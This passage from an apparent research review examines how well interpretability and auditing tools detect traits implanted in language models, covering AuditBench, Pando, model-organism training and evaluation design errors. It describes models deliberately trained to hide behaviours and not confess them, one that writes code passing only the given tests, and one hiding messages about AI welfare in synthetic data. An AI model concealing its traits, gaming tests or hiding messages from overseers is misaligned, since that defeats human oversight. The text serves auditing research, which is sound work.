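If the explanation states the rule correctly and in full, the answer to any new input is already certain, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can help. When the mutual information is above zero, the bound is loose. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits), while a yes-or-no answer can contain a whole bit. The bound also applies to an ideal predictor, which can ignore useless output, but a real investigator can do worse with a tool than without one.

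### Which tools helped

The table shows the average accuracy of the investigator's predictions across all scenarios and depths. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points on either side.

| Information added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
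| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The experimenters got the model's explanation by starting its reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting it continue. Using the explanation was the most accurate method for models that gave true explanations and the least accurate for models that gave false ones. The experimenters added the explanation and the tools to the ten answers separately, so this comparison shows which is the better addition, but not whether a tool adds anything to a true explanation.

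Only the two gradient-based methods consistently improved on the results of the investigator with no tool, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were missing or false. The plain gradient method calculates how strongly a small change in the representation of each input word would shift the model's preference between "yes" and "no", then adds up these effects for each field. Relevance patching modifies this calculation. The other methods performed about the same as using no tool. The logit lens translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they would predict, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

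Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the methods measure. For 80 car-buying models, they calculated how much of the variation in each method's scores depended on the field's name and how much depended on whether the rule used the field. With relevance patching, the name explained 3% of the variation and use in the rule explained 56%. With the logit lens, the name explained 47% and use in the rule explained 2%. Like a probe, the logit lens can pick up a field that the decision never uses, whereas gradients measure a field's effect on the answer.

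This account fits the features less well. The scores from the sparse autoencoder the investigator used depended on neither the field's name nor its role. Zhong and colleagues used ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. These autoencoders predate the implanted rules, so they may have no feature for what fine-tuning added. The result is evidence against using such autoencoders off the shelf, but it doesn't show how well autoencoders trained on the fine-tuned models would do.

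### Fields and rules

The gains from gradients look larger when the score measures whether the investigator found the right fields. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in the investigator's rule with those in the true rule. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of that advantage does not carry over to the final predictions, particularly for deep trees.

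| Tree depth, no explanation | Accuracy with no tool | Accuracy with relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

The number of possible rules explains the pattern. If every numeric field splits at its median, there are only 20 possible rules of depth 1, one for each field and direction. A wrong rule that agrees with the model half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten answers, so ten answers are usually enough to identify the right one. At depth 4, there are 210 ways to choose the fields and about 35,750 ways to label the 16 branches while keeping the answers roughly balanced. That makes 7.5 million rules, and more than 7,000 of them would match ten answers by chance.

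Knowing the four fields eliminates most of these rules but still leaves uncertainty, because ten random cars fall into only about 7.6 of the 16 branches on average and the investigator has no evidence about the others. Even with a perfect method for finding fields, the investigator would therefore have to guess many answers. The number of queries matters for the same reason. With only three answers, relevance patching's lead over the investigator with no tool grew to about ten points when explanations were missing or false.

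The gains look smaller when compared with another baseline. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that samples decision trees, keeps those that match the ten answers and combines their votes on each new input. The program doesn't use the model's internals, but it assumes, correctly, that the rule is a tree. It scored 77.1% without explanations, 76.3% with true explanations and 78.5% with false ones, about as well as plain gradients. Relevance patching beat it by 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. In this test, a correct assumption about the kind of rule was about as useful as most of what the gradients added for the language-model investigator.

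Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, work for about 25 hours on improving the investigator. After 78 experiments, it had improved accuracy by one or two points over relevance patching and had found no new source of information inside the models.

### Investigators with unlimited questions

People who audit a language model for unwanted traits can usually ask it whatever they like but don't know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of search. Pando's investigators, by contrast, know which scenario they are studying but can't choose their questions.

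It has 14 hidden behaviours. One model defends the dignity of inanimate objects, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The main versions are based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and each has a system prompt identifying it as PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant.

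The trainers implanted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, and the other from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations that found the behaviour in PRISM-4. Many of these models readily confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the trainers trained them further not to confess. They used either supervised fine-tuning on conversations with the confession edited out, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of preventing confession gives 56 models.

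The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talks to the model, uses whatever tool the experimenters gave it, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The experimenters ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
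| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply. These techniques helped only when a second language model generated many varied prompts. Without that second model, investigators never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs.

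Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the easier group, the five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

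Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. Those models had learned by predicting text that described the hidden behaviour, and text completion also has them predict text. The tool may therefore recover the trainers' description without showing how the model behaves. It is least likely to work on a model whose training contained no such description.

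Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't reach the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and never looked for the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and the investigators mistook this for flattery.

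Evidence from a model's internals was sometimes enough for investigators to identify its implanted behaviour. One model is sceptical about AI regulation when someone mentions a specific law. On the version trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess, investigators identified this in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government. But prefilling or text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 runs, so investigators could get the same information without access to the network's internals.

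AuditBench directly measures whether a tool beats good questioning, which an auditor needs to know when choosing one. Zhong and colleagues criticise it because its investigators can ask unlimited questions, which makes it hard to tell what internal access contributes. That is a fair objection to using AuditBench to test what a tool can read from activations. Its success rates should also be read with some caution, since an investigator with ten guesses can name several common faults, such as flattery, with little evidence.

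### Whether the models have the documented traits

AuditBench scores every guess against the behaviour the trainers meant to implant. To check that each model had learned its behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues gave it 50 scenarios designed to bring that behaviour out. All 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did. Training therefore had an effect, but a model could pass this comparison and still show its behaviour only occasionally.

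Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter check to another set of AuditBench models. Sheshadri and colleagues had also released versions based on Qwen3 14B, a smaller model, and Kane and colleagues screened 13 that had learned from conversations and then gone through KTO. They fixed two criteria before they ran the check:

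- The model must show its documented behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it.
- Its rate must exceed that of the original Qwen3 14B by a clear margin. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference must be above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 passed.

| Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Agreeing with users' mistakes |
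| Withholding help that could harm animals | Flattery |
| Praising Anthropic researchers' work | Self-promotion |
| Inventing citations on AI safety | Favouring Russian interests |
| Encouraging emotional attachment | Writing reward functions that an AI could exploit |
| Defending inanimate objects | Hiding messages about AI welfare in synthetic data |
| Writing code that only passes the given tests | |

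For the six models that did not pass, the AuditBench label accurately records the target but is a poor standard for scoring a method meant to describe what the model does. If an investigator reports no unusual flattery in the flattery model, the benchmark counts this as a failure, although the report may be correct. In the extreme case where those six models have no trace of their traits, a method that describes every model's behaviour perfectly would match only 7 of the 13 labels, or 54%.

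The six models probably aren't that extreme. A model that displays its trait in 40% of responses would fail the first criterion, and a subtle preference for Russian interests may be real without dominating most answers. The original Qwen3 may also flatter users a good deal, in which case the flattery model could flatter constantly and still fail the second criterion. Different trigger prompts or a different judge could also change whether some models pass. The check didn't cover the Llama models behind the success rates above or the Qwen versions trained on documents, so the figure of 7 in 13 can't be assumed to hold for them.

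Passing doesn't confirm every part of a label either. The model that praises Anthropic researchers is supposed to treat other people normally. Kane and colleagues' paired prompts, which differ only in whether the user works at Anthropic or OpenAI, are a good way to test this, but neither criterion uses the answers to the OpenAI version. A model that praised everyone's flawed plans could therefore pass.

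Kane and colleagues ran the check because they needed clear cases for testing their own method. The method fine-tunes a small share of a model's adapter parameters on examples related to a suspected behaviour, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour will learn them faster. It distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen3. Screening ruled out a missing trait as the cause of any failure, but it also removed the models with the faintest traits, which an auditor is most likely to overlook.

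A benchmark can keep those models if it publishes how often each one shows its trait and how often the original model does. It could then score methods that look for traces of training against the intended trait, and methods that describe behaviour against the measured rates.

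## Design errors that make a method look better than it is

Researchers are less likely to catch design errors that inflate a method's score than errors that lower it, such as labeling a model with a trait it never learned, because a good score gives them little reason to search for a mistake.

### The same model on both sides

The best-known error of this kind is the "inverse crime", which means testing a method on measurements simulated with the same model that the method uses to interpret them. The term comes from the study of inverse problems, in which researchers work back from measurements to whatever produced them, for example from scattered sound waves to the shape of an object. Researchers in this field often test their methods on simulated measurements. Colton and Kress coined the term in a 1992 book. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) quotes their advice that the simulator should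 have "no connection" to the method, because success would otherwise be trivial.

Suppose a researcher wants to infer one unknown, p, from one measurement, d. The true relationship is d = p + 0.5p² and p is 0.4, so the measurement is 0.48. A method that assumes d = p returns 0.48, which is 20% too high. But if the researcher also simulates the data with d = p, the measurement is 0.4 and the method returns 0.4, so its error appears to be zero.

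Parameter recovery deliberately uses the same model to generate the data and to fit it, which is known as the inverse crime. Wirgin argues that this can be useful, because if several answers fit even when the method's model is exactly right, the problem has no unique solution. In his example, someone tries to locate a mirror from one reflected wave. The reading fits the true position and every position a whole number of half-wavelengths away, and a reading at a second frequency can rule out the false ones. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that image the inside of a body from electrical measurements at its surface, also accepts using the same model for both steps as a first check that the program works.

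The review recommends using an independent simulator for any later test. Programs in this field divide the body into small cells, so the simulator's cells should be much finer than the method's and should not be made by subdividing them. To simulate noise, researchers tend to add independent random errors of equal size to every measurement, but a patient's movements and poor electrode contact cause correlated errors.

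Testing a method on a slightly changed simulator is a weak control. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a method trained on simulated wave measurements and tested on measurements from less accurate solvers, which changed some of the data by up to 10%. This test checks whether the method depends on the details of one numerical scheme, but not whether it would work if the equations were wrong. For a simulated gambler, the equivalent would be changing how the program rounds numbers while keeping the same learning rule.

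Test data and method can also share an unnoticed processing step. An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, and a fast scan records only some of them, so a reconstruction method has to fill in the rest. To test such methods, researchers often take finished images from public databases, convert them back into frequencies and discard most of these. But scanner software has often enlarged the images by adding zeros around the recorded frequencies, which leaves the real measurements in the centre, where the usual tests sample most densely.

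In *Implicit data crimes* (2022), Shimron, Tamir and colleagues found that hidden processing of the data could inflate the results of three well-known image-reconstruction methods by up to 48%. In their preprint, *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021), they showed that when the data had been enlarged twofold, as is common, a test that nominally used 17% of the data could in effect use 38% of the real measurements, and errors fell by 26% to 42%. Compressing the images as JPEGs also lowered the measured error, by 30% in one case where the reconstructions looked much the same. The score could not reveal the problem because the reference image had been through the same processing. A testbed builder would make the same mistake by smoothing an agent's logged beliefs, training a decoder on the smoothed values and then scoring it against them, and could expose the mistake by scoring against the raw log instead.

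### Wrong assumptions about how an agent chooses

When a simulated agent chooses exactly as the method assumes, the score doesn't show how well the method works on an agent that chooses differently. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which wrong assumptions matter for the three behavioural models described earlier. A wrong assumption matters in this analysis if, even with unlimited data, the inferred reward function is no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to the true one.

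| What the method gets wrong | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|
| The inverse temperature β of a softmax agent | The ranking of all policies |
| The weight of the bonus for unpredictable actions in the causal-entropy model | The ranking of all policies |
| It assumes softmax, but the agent uses another rule that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | The best policies, but not the ranking of the rest |
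| It assumes optimal choices, but the agent departs from them in any way | Nothing |
| The discount factor | Nothing |
| The transition probabilities | Nothing |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards, which doesn't change how they rank policies. A builder who varied only β would therefore conclude that the method is robust without testing the assumptions in the last three rows.

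*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far wrong assumptions can move the inferred reward from the true one. It uses STARC distances, where 0 means that two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. Any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about that far apart, so the guarantee is no better than for a reward picked at random.

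A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an analyst to infer a reward that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly but favours the opposite choice at the agent's real discount factor. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can walk straight to an exit for no reward, or visit a café on the way for a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 on leaving. It prefers the café by 1. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.901 could infer a reward of −4,504 for entering the café and 5,000 for leaving it, which fits because −4,504 + 0.901 × 5,000 = 1. But at the real discount factor, the café is worth −4,504 + 0.9 × 5,000 = −4, so the inferred reward favours going straight to the exit.

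Skalse and Abate illustrate an error about transition probabilities with a grid whose floor may be slippery. On a slippery floor, a step to the right moves the agent directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose the agent's reward is −1 for moving directly right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. If the agent believes the floor is slippery, it expects a reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 from a step to the right, so it heads right. If the floor is dry and the analyst assumes the agent knows this, the analyst will conclude that the agent is rewarded for moving right, even though its reward function favours moving left on a dry floor.

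Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards could avoid some of these worst cases, provided that the set still includes the true reward. Practical results are also less discouraging than the theorems. In their later review, they cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

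A testbed can measure how badly a particular method does between these extremes. Many behavioural studies suggest that people are sensitive to risk and discount hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly afterwards. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume neither. A builder can give the simulated agents one of these properties, increase it step by step and plot how fast the method's error grows.

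### Clues that the simulator leaves behind

Even when the simulator and the method are separate, the simulated data may contain a clue to the answer that real data lack. Researchers in causal discovery, who try to work out from a table of measurements which variables cause which, found such a clue in their standard benchmarks. The benchmarks draw a random network of causes, then compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise. If A is the only cause of B, with weight w, then

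Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise in B).

If each link in a chain from A to B to C has a weight of 1.5 and each variable has noise of variance 1, the variables have variances of 1, 3.25 and 8.3. Each variable's variance combines variation from its causes with its own noise, so sorting the variables by variance puts them in causal order.

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) measured how often sorting variables by variance puts causes before their effects. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of causes without loops.) Their measure, varsortability, is the share of causal paths that end in a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. The value expected by chance is 0.5. The average was above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice, but the value was only 0.57 in a set of real measurements of proteins in cells.

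They then built a deliberately crude baseline, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and uses regression to decide which earlier variables each one depends on. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, algorithms whose results had looked remarkably good. Reisach and colleagues explain that these algorithms adjust all the arrows together to reduce prediction error. An arrow pointing to a high-variance variable tends to reduce the error more, so NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise tend to favour arrows in the right direction from the start.

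The order of the variances depends on the units of measurement. Recording A in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can reverse the order without changing what causes what. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to have a variance of 1, NOTEARS did far worse, and sortnregress did no better than a random order. In an earlier competition on climate data, ordinary regression beat specialised causal-discovery algorithms because of a similar clue, as the size of the coefficients indicated which links existed.

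Rescaling the variables doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain where each weight and each noise variance is 1, the correlation between neighbours is 0.71 for the first pair, 0.82 for the second and 0.87 for the third. It rises because inherited variation makes up a growing share of each variable's variance. Rescaling doesn't change these correlations. Reisach and colleagues show that a rule based on this pattern gives the correct direction of a chain more often than chance, even after rescaling.

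Tests of neural networks can contain clues of the same kind, such as the single dimension of zeros and ones that a compiled transformer uses for `is_x`. Fine-tuning a trait into a language model may also leave traces that ordinary training would not. A builder can't list every clue in advance, but simple baselines will catch many of them. If ranking components by activation size finds the planted circuit as well as a sophisticated method does, the sophisticated method's score isn't evidence that it can find circuits in general.

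### Correlation and the spread of true values

Wilson and Collins warned that a wide range of simulated values can inflate the correlation between fitted and true values. If the method's errors are independent of the true values, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. Suppose a method estimates learning rates without bias and with e = 0.1. The table compares two groups of simulated learners. Typical error here means the square root of the average squared error.

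| Spread of true learning rates | Correlation | Method's typical error | Typical error of always guessing the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Evenly over 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The method is equally accurate in both groups, but most readers would consider a correlation of 0.94 excellent recovery and one of 0.50 poor. If the people in a study all have learning rates between 0.2 and 0.4, the correlation in the second row describes how well the method can tell them apart. In that range, an analyst who ignored the data and always answered 0.3 would have a smaller error than the method.

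Correlation also hides systematic errors. If a method always returns half the true learning rate, its estimates have a correlation of 1 with the true rates, even though it returns 0.4 when the true rate is 0.8. A report should give the typical error and the average bias beside the correlation, and compare them with the error of a constant guess, to expose both problems.

### Settings that only the builder could choose

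Most methods have adjustable settings, and a builder who knows the truth can choose settings that a real user could not. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* calls this "tweaking" and compares it to training a neural network on examples. Researchers often try different amounts of smoothing until the image looks right, knowing what it was meant to show. It would be no surprise if the method then did well on similar objects, and many conference papers showed excellent images of single round objects but none of complex objects.

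The learners in the second row of the table show how much tuning can exaggerate a method's accuracy. A builder who knows that their rates lie between 0.2 and 0.4 could move every estimate three quarters of the way towards 0.3. This would halve the typical error, from 0.10 to 0.05, the most that this kind of adjustment can achieve for these learners. If a user then applied the same adjustment to learners with rates spread over 0 to 1, the typical error would be 0.26, more than twice the untuned error.

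In tests of sparse autoencoders, the equivalent is telling the method how many features exist and how many fire at once. Korznikov and colleagues matched both settings to their synthetic data. This help strengthens their negative results but makes TopK's success harder to rely on, since nobody knows either number for a language model.

Tuning is legitimate if it uses only information that a user would have. Some procedures choose the settings from the data, for example by checking how well a fit predicts measurements it has not used. Otherwise, the builder can tune on one set of agents, freeze the settings and test on another. The second set should differ from the first in the quantities that guided the tuning. If every test set contains 3,200 features, holding some of the sets back won't show how the method performs when the user guesses the number of features wrongly, but running it with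 half and double the true number will.

### Judges who know the answer

Many methods return a description that someone must compare with the truth. Suppose a method reports that a language model "tries to please people". A judge who knows that the trainers implanted flattery may count this as a success, and a judge who knows that they implanted emotional attachment instead might do the same.

A builder can measure how lenient a judge is by pairing reports with the wrong labels. If the judge accepts 50% of reports with the right labels but also 30% with another model's labels, much of the apparent success comes from vague reports or generous scoring. In a stricter test, the judge reads the report and picks the trait it describes from a list.

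Lindsay warned that knowing the answer can also affect the person who runs the method, because that person decides when to stop looking. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends blind trials for simulated as well as experimental data. Its author admits that his own work contains some of the errors he describes, and says there is no dishonour in presenting failures, since every method for such problems has some.

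Choosing which runs to report after scoring them has a similar effect. Suppose a method's scores average 0.70 and vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 20 runs will score about 0.79 on average, although the method is no better. Someone who reports a single run may select it unintentionally, by rerunning the program after a disappointing result. A single run can also be lucky without any selection, and *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* points out that some software generates the same "random" numbers each time it starts, so many researchers may be testing on the same noise. Researchers can avoid these problems by fixing the number of runs beforehand, using different random numbers for each, and reporting the average and spread of them all.

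### A protocol for testing an inference method

The steps below add these controls to a test. The examples use a method that infers an agent's reward function or learning rate from its choices, but the same order also works for methods that read activations.

1. Write down what the method is supposed to find, which answers count as equivalent, how to score them and how many runs to make. Do this before running anything.
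2. Run the method on agents that fit its assumptions exactly, and continue only if it succeeds.
3. Add agents outside the method's assumptions, preferably from a simulator that someone else wrote. Change one assumption at a time, such as the discount factor, the agent's beliefs about its world or its learning rule, and increase each change gradually to see where the method starts to fail.
4. Add null agents, which go through the same construction or training but lack the trait. For a learning-rate method, these could be agents that choose at random or repeat themselves regardless of payouts. Record how often the method reports a trait anyway.
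5. Run trivial baselines on the same data. These include a constant guess, a ranking by variance or activation size, and the same method on a network with random weights. If the agent can talk, include simply asking it, so that a tool gets no credit for what a question would have revealed.
6. Divide the agents into two sets before tuning. Choose all settings on one set, freeze them, and test on held-out agents that differ in the number of features, the range of parameters or the kind of mechanism.
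7. Check that each agent has its intended trait, using evidence that doesn't come from the method. Then hide the log from whoever runs the method, and mix the null agents with the others under neutral names.
8. Give the reports to a judge who doesn't know which agent each one describes. Include some reports paired with the wrong labels, and record how often the judge accepts them.
9. Report every run, including the failures. Give the typical error and bias beside any correlation, state the range of true values, and show the results for null agents, outside agents and baselines in the same table as the main result.

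## What results on testbeds show about models trained at scale

A method can pass every step of this protocol and still fail on a model that a company has trained on far more data for many ordinary uses. Most testbed authors therefore argue that success in an easy case, where the answer is known, predicts little about harder cases, but that a method that fails in the easy case will probably fail in harder ones too.

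### The easy-case argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rely on this argument when they call their synthetic benchmark a lower-bound test. Jonas and Kording reasoned similarly about their chip, which they expected to be easier to analyse than a brain.

If every method that works on real models would also work on a testbed, then a method that fails on the testbed doesn't work on real models. This requires the testbed to be easier in every respect that matters to the method, and being smaller or simpler overall isn't enough. Some testbeds don't meet this condition. The synthetic features that Korznikov and colleagues used overlapped far more than features in a large model probably do, and the networks in InterpBench had unusually small gradients, which put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

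Whether the condition holds for model organisms matters most to people who audit language models, and the evidence on it is mixed.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Model organisms usually get their traits from narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples concern the trait. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this training leaves traces in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

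They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 samples of general text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the organism's and averaged the result across the samples. They interpreted this average difference in two ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while it processes a simple prompt and records which words the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers an ordinary question. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope produced words such as "culinary", and steering made the model respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake recipe.

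Minder and colleagues tested 33 organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts or bad advice, some had been trained to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. An investigator based on GPT-5 tried to identify what each organism had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

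| What the investigator had | Identified the broad topic (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Because every training example shares a topic, the model can reduce its training error by representing that topic all the time. They tested this on three models by taking the part of the activations along the average difference and substituting the original model's values. All three got worse at predicting their training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the models had overfit.

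Ordinary chat training on many topics left few or no traces. A method that succeeds on model organisms by reading such traces may find nothing in a model that acquired a trait during broader training. This suggests that model organisms are the easier case, as the argument requires, and that success on them is weaker evidence than it seems that a method will work on models trained at scale.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. Even one part unrelated text to ten parts trait data made the traces much weaker. However, some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, then learned the false facts less thoroughly, so weaker traits may partly explain why the traces weakened.

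### The same quirk from different recipes

Separating the two effects requires comparing organisms that show a trait equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this with three harmless quirks: a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They trained 61 organisms from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each.

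Six of the seven training recipes add the quirk to a finished model by training it on conversations, documents, or pairs of responses, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more likely. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's own training after altering some of the data to fit the quirk. This is closer to how a model might pick up a quirk by accident.

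Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "students" by distillation, training a clean model on responses from a "teacher" model that showed the quirk. The teacher and student always came from different model families, because a student can pick up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data when both start from the same model.

They adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of the integrated version's rate. They then tried four methods: steering; the logit lens; the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

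| Organisms | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given the quirk by DPO after training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

Integrated DPO gave activation oracles and steering their lowest or second-lowest scores for almost every quirk on both base models. Otherwise, the ranking of recipes changed with the quirk, the base model and the method. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. For the baking quirk, the only one checked, changing the order of the training data hardly affected the scores, which suggests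 that the differences between recipes aren't due to chance.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that student models are hard to interpret because they are never trained on the unnatural text used to train their teachers. The students learn the quirk from responses that otherwise sound normal.

If integrated DPO is the most realistic recipe, these results also suggest that standard organisms are too easy a test. But the models were small, the quirks were harmless, and the integrated recipe changed only one stage of training. Its realism is also assumed from how it works, since the study had no naturally acquired quirk for comparison.

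### Organisms that are too hard to read

Narrow training can also damage a model in ways that hide its trait. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking four things besides whether an organism shows its trait:

- general knowledge, measured by the MMLU benchmark;
- chat quality, measured by the MT-Bench benchmark;
- the naturalness of its written reasoning, measured by whether a judge can tell its solutions to maths problems from the original model's;
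- the naturalness of its activations, measured by how many of the words that Patchscope produces relate to the training topic.

Wang and colleagues tested 80 of Pando's car-buying models, which had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". On a scale where the original model scores 100%, these models scored 85.7% for chat quality and 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning. In one example they show, a model asked to explain its decision gave no reason. Retraining the models with DPO on the same decision rules improved their general knowledge, chat quality and reasoning.

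Wang and colleagues then ran nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens tended to improve most on the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in the realism measures explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the tool improved. In 19 organisms from the Lottery study, its success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores, but this evidence is limited because those organisms have only three different quirks. Still, both results suggest that the logit lens works better on organisms that stay close to the original model. Its poor performance on the original Pando models may be partly due to damage from their training.

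The relationship between realism and how easily a trait is found also depends on the trait. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of the resulting organisms. The Jacobian lens tended to reveal less about gender-biased organisms with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40) and more about race-biased organisms with higher medical accuracy (0.49). As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, these are only correlations, so they don't show that greater realism made a trait easier or harder to find.

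They also disagree with Minder and colleagues about mixing in unrelated data. In all six of their comparisons, adding general chat data made the organism's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's, because the organism copied the chat data's style. Adding chat data could also bring little benefit, since the organisms trained without it already had almost no readable traces in their activations.

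Instead, Wang and colleagues average the organism's weights with the original model's:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(organism).

In the paper's detailed example, the organism regained much of its medical accuracy as q fell. Its bias persisted at q = 0.8 and above, but was too weak to meet the paper's standard at 0.6 or below.

### Errors in both directions

If model organisms can be too hard as well as too easy, a method that fails on them may still work on natural models. Suppose half of all methods work on natural models, and 60% of the rest pass the testbed anyway, for example by detecting traces of fine-tuning. How informative a pass or a failure is then depends on the share of working methods that pass.

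| Working methods that pass the testbed | Chance that a method works, if it passes | Chance that it works, if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 0% |
| 80% | 57% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

The easy-case argument depends on the assumption in the first row. If damaged organisms cause even a fifth of working methods to fail, a method that fails still has a one in three chance of working on natural models. In the last row, the test provides no information about whether a method works on natural models.

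Using several testbeds helps if their flaws differ. In the second row, a method that fails three independent tests has only an 11% chance of working. But if all three organisms have the same damage, the second and third failures add little evidence. Szablewski and colleagues therefore advise benchmark developers to vary the training recipe as well as the quirk.

A method's failure is also more informative when another method succeeds on the same testbed. Labelled probes succeeded on SynthSAEBench, which showed that the SAEs had missed information that was present. When every method fails on a model organism, the trait may be missing or stored in an unusual form.

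### Familiar patterns in synthetic data

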